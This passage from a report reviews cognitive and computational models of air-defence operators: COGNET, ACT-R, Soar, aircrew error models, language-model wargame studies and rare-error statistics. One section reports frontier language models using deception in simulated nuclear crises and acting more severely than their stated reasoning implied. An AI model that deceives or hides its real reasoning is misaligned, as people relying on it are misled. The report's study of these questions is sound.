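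The threat panel sorts tracks into six levels, from "unknown" up to "killed". If the crew mistakes a friendly jet for a missile and the track meets the rules of engagement, it moves to the "engageable" level, which triggers the task "take track". If the jet then turns, the new data also trigger "evaluate track", because the jet is still on the threat panel. Whether the simulated officer reconsiders before firing depends on which task has the higher priority. The model can therefore represent an officer who has seen the turn but is too busy with the engagement to consider what it means. Even within "evaluate track", the officer assesses a track's intentions only if there is enough time.

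Once the simulated officer decides that a track is an airliner, the model deletes it from the threat panel, and routine updates no longer trigger an evaluation. One of the 19 perceptual rules covers an airliner that leaves its air corridor, but none covers an airliner that stays in the corridor and descends unexpectedly. The officer would reconsider that airliner only after a report or question from a colleague.

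Experts checked the model by going through scenarios step by step and judging whether its actions were valid and complete. This can reveal a missing action, but experts may find an action sensible even if an officer under pressure would not take it. Zachary and colleagues had tested an earlier COGNET model against people's shifts of attention in a vehicle-tracking task, but they report only expert reviews for the anti-air model.

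The first version of the model was on paper, so a human reader could fill small gaps. Running it on a computer meant spelling out every keystroke and condition, which the researchers thought might double the work of analysis. They later built software that could run such models.

Because of the recordings, they also added the team to the simulated officer's memory. Navy crews use "command by negation", in which a subordinate announces an intention and the superior accepts it by saying nothing, but a superior may also be silent because they did not hear. A crew can therefore have the same weakness as a weapon with a human on the loop, even if the machine itself waits for approval.

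### A simulated cruiser team

Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, modelled all 11 members of the team that runs air defence for a group of ships from an Aegis cruiser. Each member is a separate software agent. The agents send one another reports and orders, which wait in queues, so one tired or slow operator can delay everyone who needs their reports.

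Five experts with five to fifteen years of air-defence experience helped the researchers decide what to include. The user sets each agent's skill, experience and fatigue, along with the weather, the number of aircraft and the equipment's condition. Skill changes the chance that an action succeeds. Experience makes actions up to 20 per cent faster, while fatigue makes them slower and less reliable. A cautious decision-maker takes up to 30 seconds to decide, and an aggressive one takes up to 10 seconds.

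The agents also gain confidence as they evaluate more tracks. Newly qualified agents gain it most slowly, but they can eventually become more confident than experts because their score can reach 95, while experts stop at 85.

To classify a track, an agent adds up weighted scores for its course, speed, altitude, radar emissions, origin and IFF reply. The threat level, which the user chooses in advance, determines what the total means:

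| Threat level | Neutral | Suspect | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (low) | 400–499 | 500–599 | 600 or more |
| Yellow | 300–449 | 450–499 | 500 or more |
| Red (high) | 200–399 | 400–449 | 450 or more |

A track with a score of 460 is classed as neutral at threat level white, suspect at yellow and hostile at red. The weights also vary with the threat level, so the same aircraft's score may change too. Varying the classification in this way is a simple means of representing a crew that expects an attack, as the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg did. The agents do not check whether a track behaves as its label implies. A track labelled as a missile may score lower if it turns away, because it is no longer approaching, but the program has no rule that such a turn is odd for a missile.

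In 170 tests, ten for each setting, Calfee and Rowe found that skill and fatigue affected errors much more than they affected speed. For the officer in charge of the group's air defence, moving from one extreme of fatigue to the other changed the error rate by 67 per cent on average but task time by only 4 per cent. The programmers had already specified that tired people make more mistakes, so this result is not independent evidence that fatigue increases errors. The simulation is more useful for working out how individual mistakes and delays add up across a team.

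In one comparison, a team with an exhausted expert in charge of rested beginners did better than a team with a rested beginner in charge of exhausted experts. Calfee and Rowe suggest that the team's condition matters more than its commander's. But the first team also had the expert commander, so the result could equally mean that an expert commander matters most. They would have needed to change the commander and the crew separately to find out.

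Nine air-defence experts rated the realism of the simulation's responses to changes in its settings. Their average ratings ranged from 4.3 to 6.2 out of 7, with the lowest for commanders' decision styles. The raters were not fully independent, because they worked at a training centre that had also supplied experts for the design. The test scenarios were also easier than the real cases, because neutral aircraft always answered IFF and the researchers switched off defensive measures. The tests therefore could not show how often the simulated team would shoot down an airliner that did not reply.

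### ACT-R and the time it takes to remember

The cruiser simulation takes its decision times from experts' estimates. ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), developed by the psychologist John Anderson, takes many of its times from laboratory experiments on memory, attention and movement. It is a cognitive architecture, a general computer theory of the mind in which researchers write models of particular tasks. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) explains that the shared theory limits modellers to psychologically plausible designs, and that they can check a model by giving it the same experiment as human participants.

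*A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) describes two levels in ACT-R. The symbolic level contains if–then rules and facts, such as "friendly jets turn south at this point". The subsymbolic level contains numbers that determine which fact the model retrieves, how quickly it retrieves it, and which rule it uses.

ACT-R has separate modules for vision, hearing, memory and movement, each with a buffer that holds a single item. In every cycle, it compares its rules with the contents of the buffers. If several rules match, it carries out the one with the highest utility, a number that can rise or fall with experience. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, so 20 rules in a row take about a second. Eye movements, speech and memory searches take extra time.

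When the track labelled as a missile turns, one rule might direct the operator's eyes to it. A second rule could search memory for objects that turn that way, and a third could start a radio call if the search returns "friendly aircraft". The three cycles take only about 0.15 seconds, but the sequence stops if the operator never notices the turn or the memory search fails. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes a model of noticing based on ACT-R, in which a pilot perceives an item only if its activation exceeds a threshold. Tests suggested that the model could help designers improve cockpit displays.

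#### Common and rare patterns

Activation also governs memory. It rises each time a person uses an item and then decays. If a person used an item n times, and t₁ to tₙ are the times since each use, its basic activation is

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

where d is the rate of forgetting, usually 0.5. The time needed to retrieve the item is

T = F × e^−B

where F is a constant. Because e^−B equals one divided by the sum in brackets, doubling the sum halves the retrieval time.

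A hypothetical operator has practised a missile attack every day for 100 days, most recently yesterday. With time in days, the sum is 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√100, or about 18.6. The operator has met a friendly jet labelled as a missile only once, 100 days ago, so the sum for that pattern is 1/√100, or 0.1. The rare pattern therefore takes about 186 times as long to retrieve. Most of this difference comes from the number of encounters, because the rare pattern would still take 100 times as long without any forgetting (d = 0).

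A person may also fail to retrieve a weak memory at all. ACT-R represents this with a threshold τ and some random noise s:

P(retrieval) = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − B)/s))

The table uses assumed values of one second for F, 0 for τ and 0.5 for s. It also shows what happens if the operator rehearses the rare pattern once. The times are calculated without the noise or the threshold.

| Operator's experience of the pattern | Sum | B | Retrieval time | Chance of retrieval |
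|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day for 100 days | 18.6 | 2.9 | 0.05 s | 99.7% |
| Once, 100 days ago | 0.1 | −2.3 | 10 s | 1% |
| Once, 100 days ago, and rehearsed yesterday | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 s | 55% |
| The same operator 30 days later | 0.27 | −1.3 | 3.7 s | 7% |

With this threshold, the model stops searching memory after one second. The operator would therefore be far more likely to fail to remember the rare pattern than to spend ten seconds recalling it. One rehearsal improves recall a great deal the next day, but most of the benefit is gone a month later.

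These figures illustrate the theory, and nobody has measured them in weapon operators. Cues can also raise an item's activation. In the example, the turn on the screen would have to add about 5.2 to the rare pattern's activation to make that pattern as easy to recall as the missile attack. Some ACT-R models also accept imperfect matches, so they can recall the familiar missile pattern even though the turn does not fit it, much as a crew might explain the turn away.

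The prediction also depends on how the modeller divides the operator's experience into separate memories. If the relevant memory is "a friendly jet with a missile label", the operator has used it once. If it is "aircraft coming home turn at this point", the operator may have used it every day and can recall it in a fraction of a second. Two modellers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same equation and service record. Interviews could help them choose by showing whether experts think of the event as a rare kind of fault or as a familiar flight path with the wrong label.

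#### Radar displays and electronic disruption

*An initial cognitive model of a radar detection task* (Hough, Stevens and colleagues, 2023) used ACT-R to model people monitoring a radar display. An earlier experiment had tested how crowded displays and electronic warfare, which includes attempts to disrupt an operator's work, affected people's ability to detect threats. The researchers gave their model a smaller version of the radar task and varied what it had to do, the number of targets, and whether friendly objects appeared as distractions.

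Their model reproduced patterns in human performance across the conditions, mostly with ACT-R's default settings. This is encouraging because the researchers tuned few parameters to fit the data. But a model that can follow several targets among friendly distractors may still fail to predict when an operator will doubt a computer's label, especially if the disruption has created a false track that behaves like a missile.

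*A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation* describes an ACT-R model of a mock surveillance job. Eight people did an easy version of the job for 30 minutes and a hard version for another 30, searching displays, listening to radio chatter, watching for signals and combining cues into a decision. The researchers compared the model with the participants' behaviour and want to use it to answer "what-if" questions, such as whether an overloaded operator would perform better with one task removed. Data from eight participants can show whether the model is roughly right about ordinary workload, but they provide little information about unusual individuals or rare mistakes.

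*Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025) notes that ACT-R also has no built-in mechanisms for social and emotional factors. A modeller who wants to include startle, or a junior sailor's reluctance to contradict the captain, has to add it and justify the values used. Soar, another widely used architecture, shares several of ACT-R's limitations.

### Soar and the problem of brittleness

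Soar stands for "State, Operator And Result", where an "operator" is a possible action, not a person. Rules propose actions for the current state, other rules rank them, and the program carries out the preferred one. If the rules propose no action or don't determine which one to prefer, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. It can store the solution as a new rule, so it doesn't have to solve the same problem again.

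The best-documented military use of Soar is TacAir-Soar, which simulates pilots and controllers in training exercises. Nielsen, Beard and Lisse (2003), in *Causal Models and Learning for Robust Human Behavior Models*, say it contains about 8,000 rules for navigation, communication, coordination and tactics. The simulated pilots receive a mission and fly it without supervision. Fewer people have used Soar to model operators at consoles. The Navy's simulation software did not represent how watch-station operators think, so Zhao (2016), in *Applying the SOAR Architecture to Model Cognitive Functions in a Kill Chain*, proposed a Soar model of them but gave no results.

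Even 8,000 rules cannot cover every situation. Nielsen and colleagues call a program brittle if it stops behaving reasonably in conditions its developers did not anticipate. Its knowledge may be wrong, incomplete, out of date, contradictory or too vague to use. People's knowledge has the same faults, but they often realise that something has gone wrong and try something else, while a brittle program may get stuck, crash or repeat an action that is not working.

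Brittleness is a particular problem in an operator model because a missing rule can look like a prediction about behaviour. If a simulated operator does nothing when a track labelled as a missile turns, the output doesn't show whether the model is predicting that a real operator would freeze or the programmer forgot to write a rule for turning tracks.

A missing rule does not always produce an impasse. Suppose a program has the rule "if the label says missile and the track is approaching, recommend firing", but no rule about turns. The firing rule still applies to an approaching jet mislabelled as a missile, so the program recommends firing and no impasse occurs. Soar's subgoals help when the program has no acceptable action, but not when an action fits its rules and is wrong.

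#### Teaching a program to recover

Nielsen and colleagues enabled TacAir-Soar to detect some of its own failures by comparing the expected result of an action with the actual result. For instance, if a simulated pilot orders a turn, the heading should start to change. If it does not, the program tries to diagnose the problem and sets a fallback goal of correcting it.

The program uses a simple map of causes to choose a correction. If the aircraft is too slow, the map shows that more acceleration will raise its speed. The program tries an action, checks whether it works within a time limit, and records the outcome. The next time it makes the same diagnosis, it prefers the action with the best record.

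The researchers tested this by deleting the simulated pilots' rules at random and running missions with and without the recovery system. In the first trials, in 2001, deleting five rules caused 12.25 per cent of missions to fail without the recovery system and 10 per cent with it. When they deleted 55 rules, fewer than one in 100, the system raised the success rate by 5.25 percentage points. They describe that as a 6.9 per cent improvement, which implies that about three-quarters of the missions failed without it.

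Most of those failures involved planning or communication, which the recovery system did not yet cover. After the researchers extended the system, the program recovered from every failure in the areas the system covered, and its overall effectiveness at recovery increased fourfold. They also made the comparison fairer by deleting the same rules from both versions.

Deleting rules is a useful test of missing knowledge, but it does not reproduce an unforeseen situation. Nielsen and colleagues knew how to handle each test mission before they removed the rule and could say what success would look like, neither of which would be possible with an unforeseen fault. They acknowledge that their method detects gross errors but misses subtle ones, such as incorrect target coordinates.

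The method suits flying better than weapon engagements because a simulated pilot can add thrust, watch the speed, and then try something else. A crew that has shot down a friendly jet cannot undo the shot to test another explanation. In a model of a weapon crew, recovery therefore has to begin with a reversible check, such as a radio call, and the model must include something that prompts the crew to check before anything has visibly gone wrong.

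Another remedy is to store examples instead of writing a rule for every case. An ACT-R model can retrieve the past case that most resembles the current track and repeat the action that worked then. It is less likely to get stuck in a new situation because it can usually find an action to take. It is still unreliable in rare events, because the closest example may be a missile drill, and a friendly-fire case that the operator met only once will have low activation, which makes it harder to retrieve.

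### Adding errors to simulated aircrew

The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) reports that users of military simulations found the simulated forces too predictable, partly because trainees could learn to beat the program. They wanted the forces' behaviour to vary through reasoning and individual differences as well as chance.

Analysts simulating air combat had modelled aircraft and missiles in detail but often assumed that the crews made no mistakes. *The Method and Application of Aircrew Proficiency to High-Fidelity Mission Models* (Emanuel, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), describes a model that adds errors from real training to simulated Navy fighter crews.

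The Navy had recorded crews' performance in major exercises since 2015. Observers noted whether each missile shot or defensive manoeuvre met the published standard and, if a crew was late, by how much. They also recorded the crew's training and experience. APL combined these data with tactics manuals and advice from experienced aviators.

Each simulated crew is in one state at a time, such as patrolling, intercepting, attacking or defending, and moves to another when a condition is met. For example, a crew on patrol starts an intercept when a threat crosses a set line. Each crew has its own picture of the battle, which may be incomplete or wrong. After an hour's training, experts could read a diagram of these states and transitions, which were hard to find in the original program because its code could be hundreds of thousands of lines long.

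At each critical step, the model decides at random whether the crew acts correctly. The probability is the number of correct actions by similar crews divided by their attempts. If a crew is late, the model draws the delay from an exponential distribution, for which

P(delay longer than t) = e^(−t/m)

where m is the average delay. With an average of 5 seconds, about 5 per cent of late crews would take more than 15 seconds.

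This formula assumes that a crew is equally likely to correct its mistake in any 3-second period, however long the mistake has lasted. That may be reasonable for a pilot who is slow to start a manoeuvre, but it fits poorly with naval officers who kept their first assessment of a threat for an entire scenario. If people become more attached to an explanation as they add reasons for it, very long delays will be more common than the formula predicts.

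The model also assumes that errors are independent and that the crew's chance of error stays the same throughout a mission. Emanuel and colleagues say they lacked the time and scope to investigate more complicated versions. In a weapon crew, assuming independence could hide much of the danger. Suppose two operators each overlook a wrong label one time in ten. Both will overlook it one time in a hundred if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they make the same mistakes because they share a faulty display.

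Another version of the model draws the crew's error rate from a range, instead of using a single average, to represent uncertainty about that rate. Two groups that both act correctly 75 per cent of the time on average can produce different patterns of wins and losses if one is much less consistent from mission to mission, even if their average results are similar.

The simulation produces results such as the number of aircraft each side loses. Experts check replays for strange behaviour, and the results of a simulated exercise should agree with those of the real one. The Navy used these studies in decisions about training and equipment between 2017 and 2020. The results of the real exercises are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the simulation matched the crews.

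Johns Hopkins APL's *Modeling Warfighter Decision-Making* describes its advance as adding unusual responses to simulations that had shown only by-the-book conduct. Emanuel and colleagues define perfect performance as following the accepted tactics without error, so most of these responses count as worse performance. A crew that rightly abandons the drill because it does not fit the situation could count as having made a mistake. The method therefore works well for studying crews that perform a known task less well than the manual assumes. It helps little when the manual is wrong for a deviation, or when the deviation is so rare that the training data contain no examples.

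### Language models as simulated experts

A large language model can respond to events that no programmer foresaw, because it does not need a separate rule for each situation. A researcher describes the event in ordinary words and asks the model to answer as an experienced officer. The simulated officer will rarely lack a response, but failures are harder to see, because a fluent answer may bear little relation to what a real officer would do.

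#### The 2024 wargame

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with 214 people who had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds in national security. The experts played in 48 teams and advised the American president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, they recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Before the second move, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia, and the teams had to plan a response.

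The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate teams in the same game. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, they found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were worse stand-ins for the experts by this measure. All three models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

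The simulated teams were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises the study as finding that language models were significantly more aggressive than people, which omits the finding about holding fire.

The models also represented differences between people poorly. Descriptions of the players' backgrounds had no significant effect on the results, even when the researchers described all the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Simulated discussions contained little real disagreement. This is a serious weakness for operator modelling, which has to explain why Rogers fired on an aircraft that Carlson judged to be no threat, and predict whether a crew member with doubts will speak up.

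#### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. They gave the models the same briefings and choices as business-school students in four crisis simulations, three about international crises and one about a wildfire in the United States. The students were not national-security experts, so the study does not directly update the 2024 comparison.

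In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each decision had three to six options, so random guesses would have agreed about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The models therefore predicted the students' exact choices no better than guessing in the second round.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that the models and students diverged as the situation developed. Part of the drop in agreement may have occurred because the second-round average left out the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement but only one round. Comparing both rounds in the other three simulations would show how much agreement fell.

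The models' explanations for their choices were also mainly about cooperation, stability and reducing risk, with little reasoning about an opponent's hostile aims. Yet the models' actions became significantly more severe between rounds. A researcher who read only the explanations might therefore expect more restraint than there was.

Frontier models appear more strategically capable in *AI Arms and Influence*, where they play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Solopova and colleagues describe these models as using deception and reasoning about what their opponents believed. Such abilities could make a language model a better practice opponent, but they do not make it better at predicting the decisions of a tired officer, who may not think about the other side at all.

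Research on other kinds of decisions suggests that more capable models may not be better at simulating operators. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) cites evidence that frontier models often become "hyper-rational" on economic tests and so represent ordinary people less well. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) warns that models may lack the inconsistency and changing rules of thumb found in human decisions, which an operator model has to include.

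*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that more detailed personas do not make language models faithful to individuals. Telling a model that an officer has ten years' service and distrusts IFF may therefore not improve its predictions of that officer's decisions.

Language models do better at reproducing broad patterns. In an experiment on how people update their beliefs, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models reproduced several regularities in people's average ratings. But the results differed between models, and the researchers concluded that anyone who uses a model in place of human participants must check it against human data for each hypothesis.

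None of these experiments used a language model to simulate an operator with only seconds to decide. A model's response time depends on its computer and the length of the text, and has no fixed relation to a person's, so a modeller would need another source for reaction times, such as ACT-R or a simulator. Well-known accidents are also poor tests, because the model's training data may include the outcome, such as the fact that the aircraft in the USS Vincennes case was an airliner.

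*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* recommends using language models to explore ideas before running human experiments. In air defence, a researcher could ask a model for 50 ways a crew might explain away a turn by a supposed missile. Experienced operators could discard the implausible explanations, and the researcher could build the rest into simulator scenarios to see which ones real crews accept.

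## Testing predictions about events that almost never happen

An operator model may predict how often a crew will fire on a friendly aircraft, but there are very few real shootdowns to check the prediction against. Researchers cannot easily produce more cases in a simulator, because crews who keep meeting surprises start to expect them. Several methods avoid part of this problem, but each depends on assumptions that also need testing.

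### How little eleven engagements show

American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements in 2003, an error rate of 18 per cent. Because there were so few engagements, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 2.3 to 51.8 per cent. If the true rate were 2.3 per cent, the probability of two or more errors would be only 2.5 per cent, as would the probability of two or fewer if the true rate were 51.8 per cent. The record is therefore consistent both with a model that predicts errors in 5 per cent of engagements and with one that predicts errors in 50 per cent.

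Even this wide interval assumes that the engagements were independent and equally risky. They were not, because commanders changed the launch procedure after the first shootdown.

Counting flights instead of engagements gives a very different rate. According to the U.S. Army, coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties in a theatre with 54 Patriot batteries. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about 1 in 20,000, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. Many of those flights may never have come near a battery, so the risk to an aircraft that did was probably higher. A modeller has to say whether a predicted rate is per flight, per wrong label or per engagement.

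Suppose an army wants to show that a crew's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the number of error-free trials needed for 95 per cent confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Under the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error. One error raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials, and two errors raise it to about 6,300. If each trial lasted 25 minutes, like the Navy's TADMUS scenarios, 3,000 trials would take 1,250 hours.

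Repeated trials with the same crew also provide less information than the same number of trials with different crews. If each crew completes m trials, a common approximation for the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike one crew's results are. With 100 crews, 30 trials each and a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth only about 770. Even with no errors, they would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 260.

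One way to reduce the number of trials is to split the prediction in two:

P(crew fires on a friendly aircraft) = P(wrong label) × P(crew fires | wrong label)

If the computer labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile, and crews fire on one in ten of those, they will fire on 1 friendly aircraft in 10,000. Engineers can estimate the labelling error rate without a crew, by running the software on thousands of recorded flights. Showing that crews fire on fewer than 10 per cent of the mislabelled aircraft takes only 29 error-free trials. But crews in such a test meet wrong labels far more often than crews on duty, and the research on rare targets suggests that this makes people more willing to object.

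Running an operator model a million times gives a precise error rate for the model but adds no information about real crews. If the model wrongly assumes that every operator notices a turning track, each run will repeat that mistake.

### Multiplying a base rate

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the chance of rare errors. In human reliability analysis, they start with a base error rate for a type of task and adjust it for conditions such as stress and poor training. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a simple version called SPAR-H, which first appeared in 1995. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces where its numbers came from.

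SPAR-H divides tasks into diagnosis, which covers all the thinking, and action, such as pressing a button. The base error rate is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The table applies the 1995 multipliers to two hypothetical crews who must decide whether a track labelled as a missile really is one, with all other conditions assumed to be normal.

| | Experienced, well-trained crew | Inexperienced, poorly trained crew |
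|---|---|---|
| Base rate for diagnosis | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| High threat and stress, adequate time | × 5 | × 5 |
| Experience and training | × 0.5 | × 10 |
| Chance of a wrong diagnosis | 0.025 | 0.5 |

The same multipliers give action error rates of 0.0025 for the first crew and 0.05 for the second. Adding these to the diagnosis error rates gives totals of about 3 per cent and 55 per cent.

Now suppose the second crew also communicates badly, for which SPAR-H has a multiplier of 10. The chance of a wrong diagnosis becomes 0.01 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 5, which is impossible for a probability. The 2005 version avoids this by applying a correction when three or more conditions are unfavourable. With base rate b and combined multiplier M, the corrected probability is

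bM / (b(M − 1) + 1)

Here the corrected answer is 0.83. The correction keeps the answer below 1, but nobody derived it from observations of crews working under several bad conditions at once.

The multipliers vary in quality. The developers took those for stress and training from THERP, an older and more detailed method. They had no comparable figures for poor communication, so they reasoned that it was about as harmful as poor training and used the same number. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the effects of different conditions may not multiply and may not be independent.

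*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) warns analysts against counting one difficulty twice. A complex task takes longer, for example, so an analyst might penalise a crew for both complexity and lack of time when complexity is the only problem. In an air-defence engagement, stress, time pressure and confusion usually arrive together, so two careful analysts could separate them differently.

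The base rate for diagnosis is hard to apply to fast engagements because it comes from THERP's estimate for control-room staff who have 30 minutes. THERP treats any diagnosis attempted within the first minute as certain to fail. Hawley puts the time available in the Tornado engagement at less than 10 seconds, and the British inquiry put it at about a minute. Read literally, THERP implies that no crew could have diagnosed the problem in either time. Whaley and colleagues instead compare the time available with the time the task requires. This method suits experts who recognise a pattern in seconds, but the analyst must then know how long a crew needs to recognise a wrong label.

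#### How accurate the estimates are

In a British test published in 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues had 30 assessors estimate error rates for tasks whose real rates the researchers knew. Each assessor used one of three methods, including THERP and HEART, which also multiplies a base rate. About 72 per cent of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the real rate. That may be accurate enough to decide which of two tasks deserves attention, but if the real rate is 1 in 100, estimates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 both count as successes.

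A later international study compared analysts' predictions with the performance of 14 nuclear crews in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Different methods sometimes gave very different probabilities for the same task. Fourteen crews were too few to measure low error rates directly, so the study could test predictions about difficult tasks much better than predictions about rare mistakes. Nuclear crews generally have written procedures and many minutes to act, so these results give little reason to trust estimates for weapon crews.

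Herberger and Boring point out that SPAR-H's figures apply to whole tasks and do not necessarily carry over to the steps within them, so they may not be valid for each step of a simulated engagement. A newer method from the NRC, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. This suits weapon crews better because it distinguishes an operator who never saw the turn from one who saw it and explained it away.

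### Listing the sequences nobody planned

SPAR-H estimates the chance of an error only after an analyst has identified the error. Before 2003, an analyst could have calculated the chance that a tactical director would wrongly order a shot without considering that an order to ready the launchers could also result in a shot.

Monterey Phoenix, a modelling tool from the US Naval Postgraduate School, helps analysts find such sequences. The analyst describes what each person or machine can do, then how they affect one another. The tool generates every combination up to a chosen size, and the analyst can search the results for a pattern, such as a launch that nobody approved.

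Quartuccio (2018), in *Identifying Decision Patterns Using Monterey Phoenix*, built an example from two accidents, a plane crash and a death during surgery. In both, a leader concentrated on one problem while a more urgent one developed, and ignored a subordinate who had noticed it. His model has seven two-way choices: whether there is a problem, whether the leader perceives the situation correctly, whether the subordinate does, whether the subordinate speaks up, whether the leader listens, whether the decision is right, and whether the outcome is good. These produce 2⁷, or 128, possible sequences. In one pattern he describes, a crew misreads the situation but still makes the right decision, which accident investigators would rarely see because no accident follows.

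A simplified version of the F/A-18 shootdown shows how the method could help with weapon crews. The computer has labelled a track as a missile, and four conditions can each be true or false: there really is a missile, the batteries are in automatic mode, the director orders the launchers to ready, and someone approves a shot. A launch follows if the launchers are ready and either the batteries are in automatic mode or someone approves. Of the 16 combinations, six end in a launch. Nobody has approved a shot in two of those six, and one of those two has no missile. An analyst who searched for unapproved launches would have found the sequence that destroyed the F/A-18.

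If one sequence among 16 is bad, its probability may be higher or lower than one in 16. Analysts can calculate a sequence's probability from the probability of each choice in it, but they often lack those numbers. Quartuccio's method also leaves out details such as distance and physical performance, so analysts need another model to determine whether a crew could intervene in time.

Thirty two-way choices in a row produce more than a billion sequences, so Monterey Phoenix relies on the small scope hypothesis, the idea that most design faults already appear in small examples. A model with one director and two batteries may well expose a confusing order, but it will miss an operator who loses track of aircraft only when there are 40 on the screen. The tool also cannot include radar interference unless the analyst has thought of it. It is most useful for choosing the few sequences to test in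 a simulator trial, where each surprise works only a limited number of times.

### Scoring a crew when no answer is clearly right

A trial also needs a way to judge the crew's actions, because neither the outcome nor obedience to the procedure is enough on its own. *Behavior Envelopes for Defining Performance Metrics in Complex Scenarios* (Phillips, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative.

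A behaviour envelope has three parts: the context in which it applies, the conduct that experts expect in that context, and a score for how closely the observed conduct matches. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers often check a few important conditions instead of specifying everything a program should do. Experts can likewise start with envelopes for the most critical moments of an engagement and add others later.

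For a weapon crew, the context might be a track that is labelled a missile but is slowing down, with at least 30 seconds left to decide. The expectation might be that someone seeks a second source of information before the crew fires. A crew could score 1 for doing this within 10 seconds, 0.5 for doing it after 20 seconds, and 0 for never doing it.

Phillips and colleagues show why scoring each pilot separately may not be enough. In their example, three aircraft attack three missile sites so that a fourth can reach its target. The first three pilots follow the plan, use their weapons and leave. Three unexpected enemy aircraft then arrive, and the fourth pilot has to choose between abandoning the mission and probably dying. No single pilot's decision caused the failure. An envelope for the whole group makes it possible to score whether the group used its weapons too early, given the threats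 that remained.

Experts still have to choose the expectations and scores, and Phillips and colleagues say that a library of envelopes for real missions has yet to be written. *Creating a Tactical Pilot's Assistant for Combat Operations in Contested Denied Environments* (Bennett, Bell and colleagues, 2017) describes software that can help cover the range of situations. It varies the settings of a simulated mission at random, runs the mission many times and derives expectations from the results. However, these expectations will be unrealistic if the simulated pilots are.

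An envelope can also flag good judgement as a departure if the people who defined it did not foresee the situation. When a departure is flagged, someone should therefore ask the crew what they were thinking before anyone records an error.

### What counts as validation

Validation means checking a model's predictions against behaviour that was not used to build it. Researchers often call weaker checks validation too. In *COMBAT-AFRL/711*, Morris, Stevens and colleagues (2024) added existing models of pilot fatigue and laser dazzle to a wargame, and validated the new software by comparing its output with that of the original models. This comparison can show that the programmers copied the models correctly, but not that real pilots would perform as the software predicts. Expert reviews, such as those of the COGNET and cruiser-team simulations, show only that the simulated behaviour looks plausible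 to people who know the job.

A stricter check compares a model with people doing the same task. *Modeling Operator Performance through Task-Oriented Machine Learning* (Vandrovec, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) describes a model of the operators of the Triton, a large US Navy surveillance drone that must avoid other aircraft. An earlier model, which followed rules for what an operator should do, had made the drone look safer than it was. The researchers therefore recorded operators in a simulator, including where they looked and what they said, and trained a new model on this data.

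The new model's outcomes were close to the operators'. It let another aircraft inside the largest of three safety zones in 38 per cent of encounters, compared with 42 per cent in 65 human trials. For the two smaller zones, the model and the operators had the same rates, 5 per cent and zero. But the comparison used the same set of encounters as the trials that supplied the training data, so it shows that the model could reproduce familiar encounters but gives little evidence of how it would handle new ones.

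An early version of the model matched the operators' judgements less well. Its judgements of whether an approaching aircraft mattered differed from theirs by 8 to 86 per cent, depending on the type of encounter. Task times differed significantly in only 3 of 43 comparisons, but some comparisons may have had as few as five observations from each side, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The researchers had planned to test each task separately but switched to testing overall outcomes, partly because of the schedule.

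Neither the operators nor the model had a near mid-air collision. By the rule of three, 65 human trials without one show only that the operators' rate is probably below about 5 per cent. The trials supplied the least data on near misses, the encounters that mattered most for safety. There were only seven examples, too few for machine learning, so the researchers used experts' rules to evaluate threats.

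A model that matches outcomes but not the process behind them can lead to bad decisions. Suppose real crews notice half of all wrong labels and question 80 per cent of those they notice, so they question 40 per cent overall. A model in which crews notice 80 per cent and question half of those also gives 40 per cent. Now suppose an army is considering a display that would make crews notice every wrong label. The model predicts that crews would question 50 per cent of wrong labels, but real crews would question 80 per cent. The army might reject the display because the model predicts a gain of 10 percentage points instead of 40.

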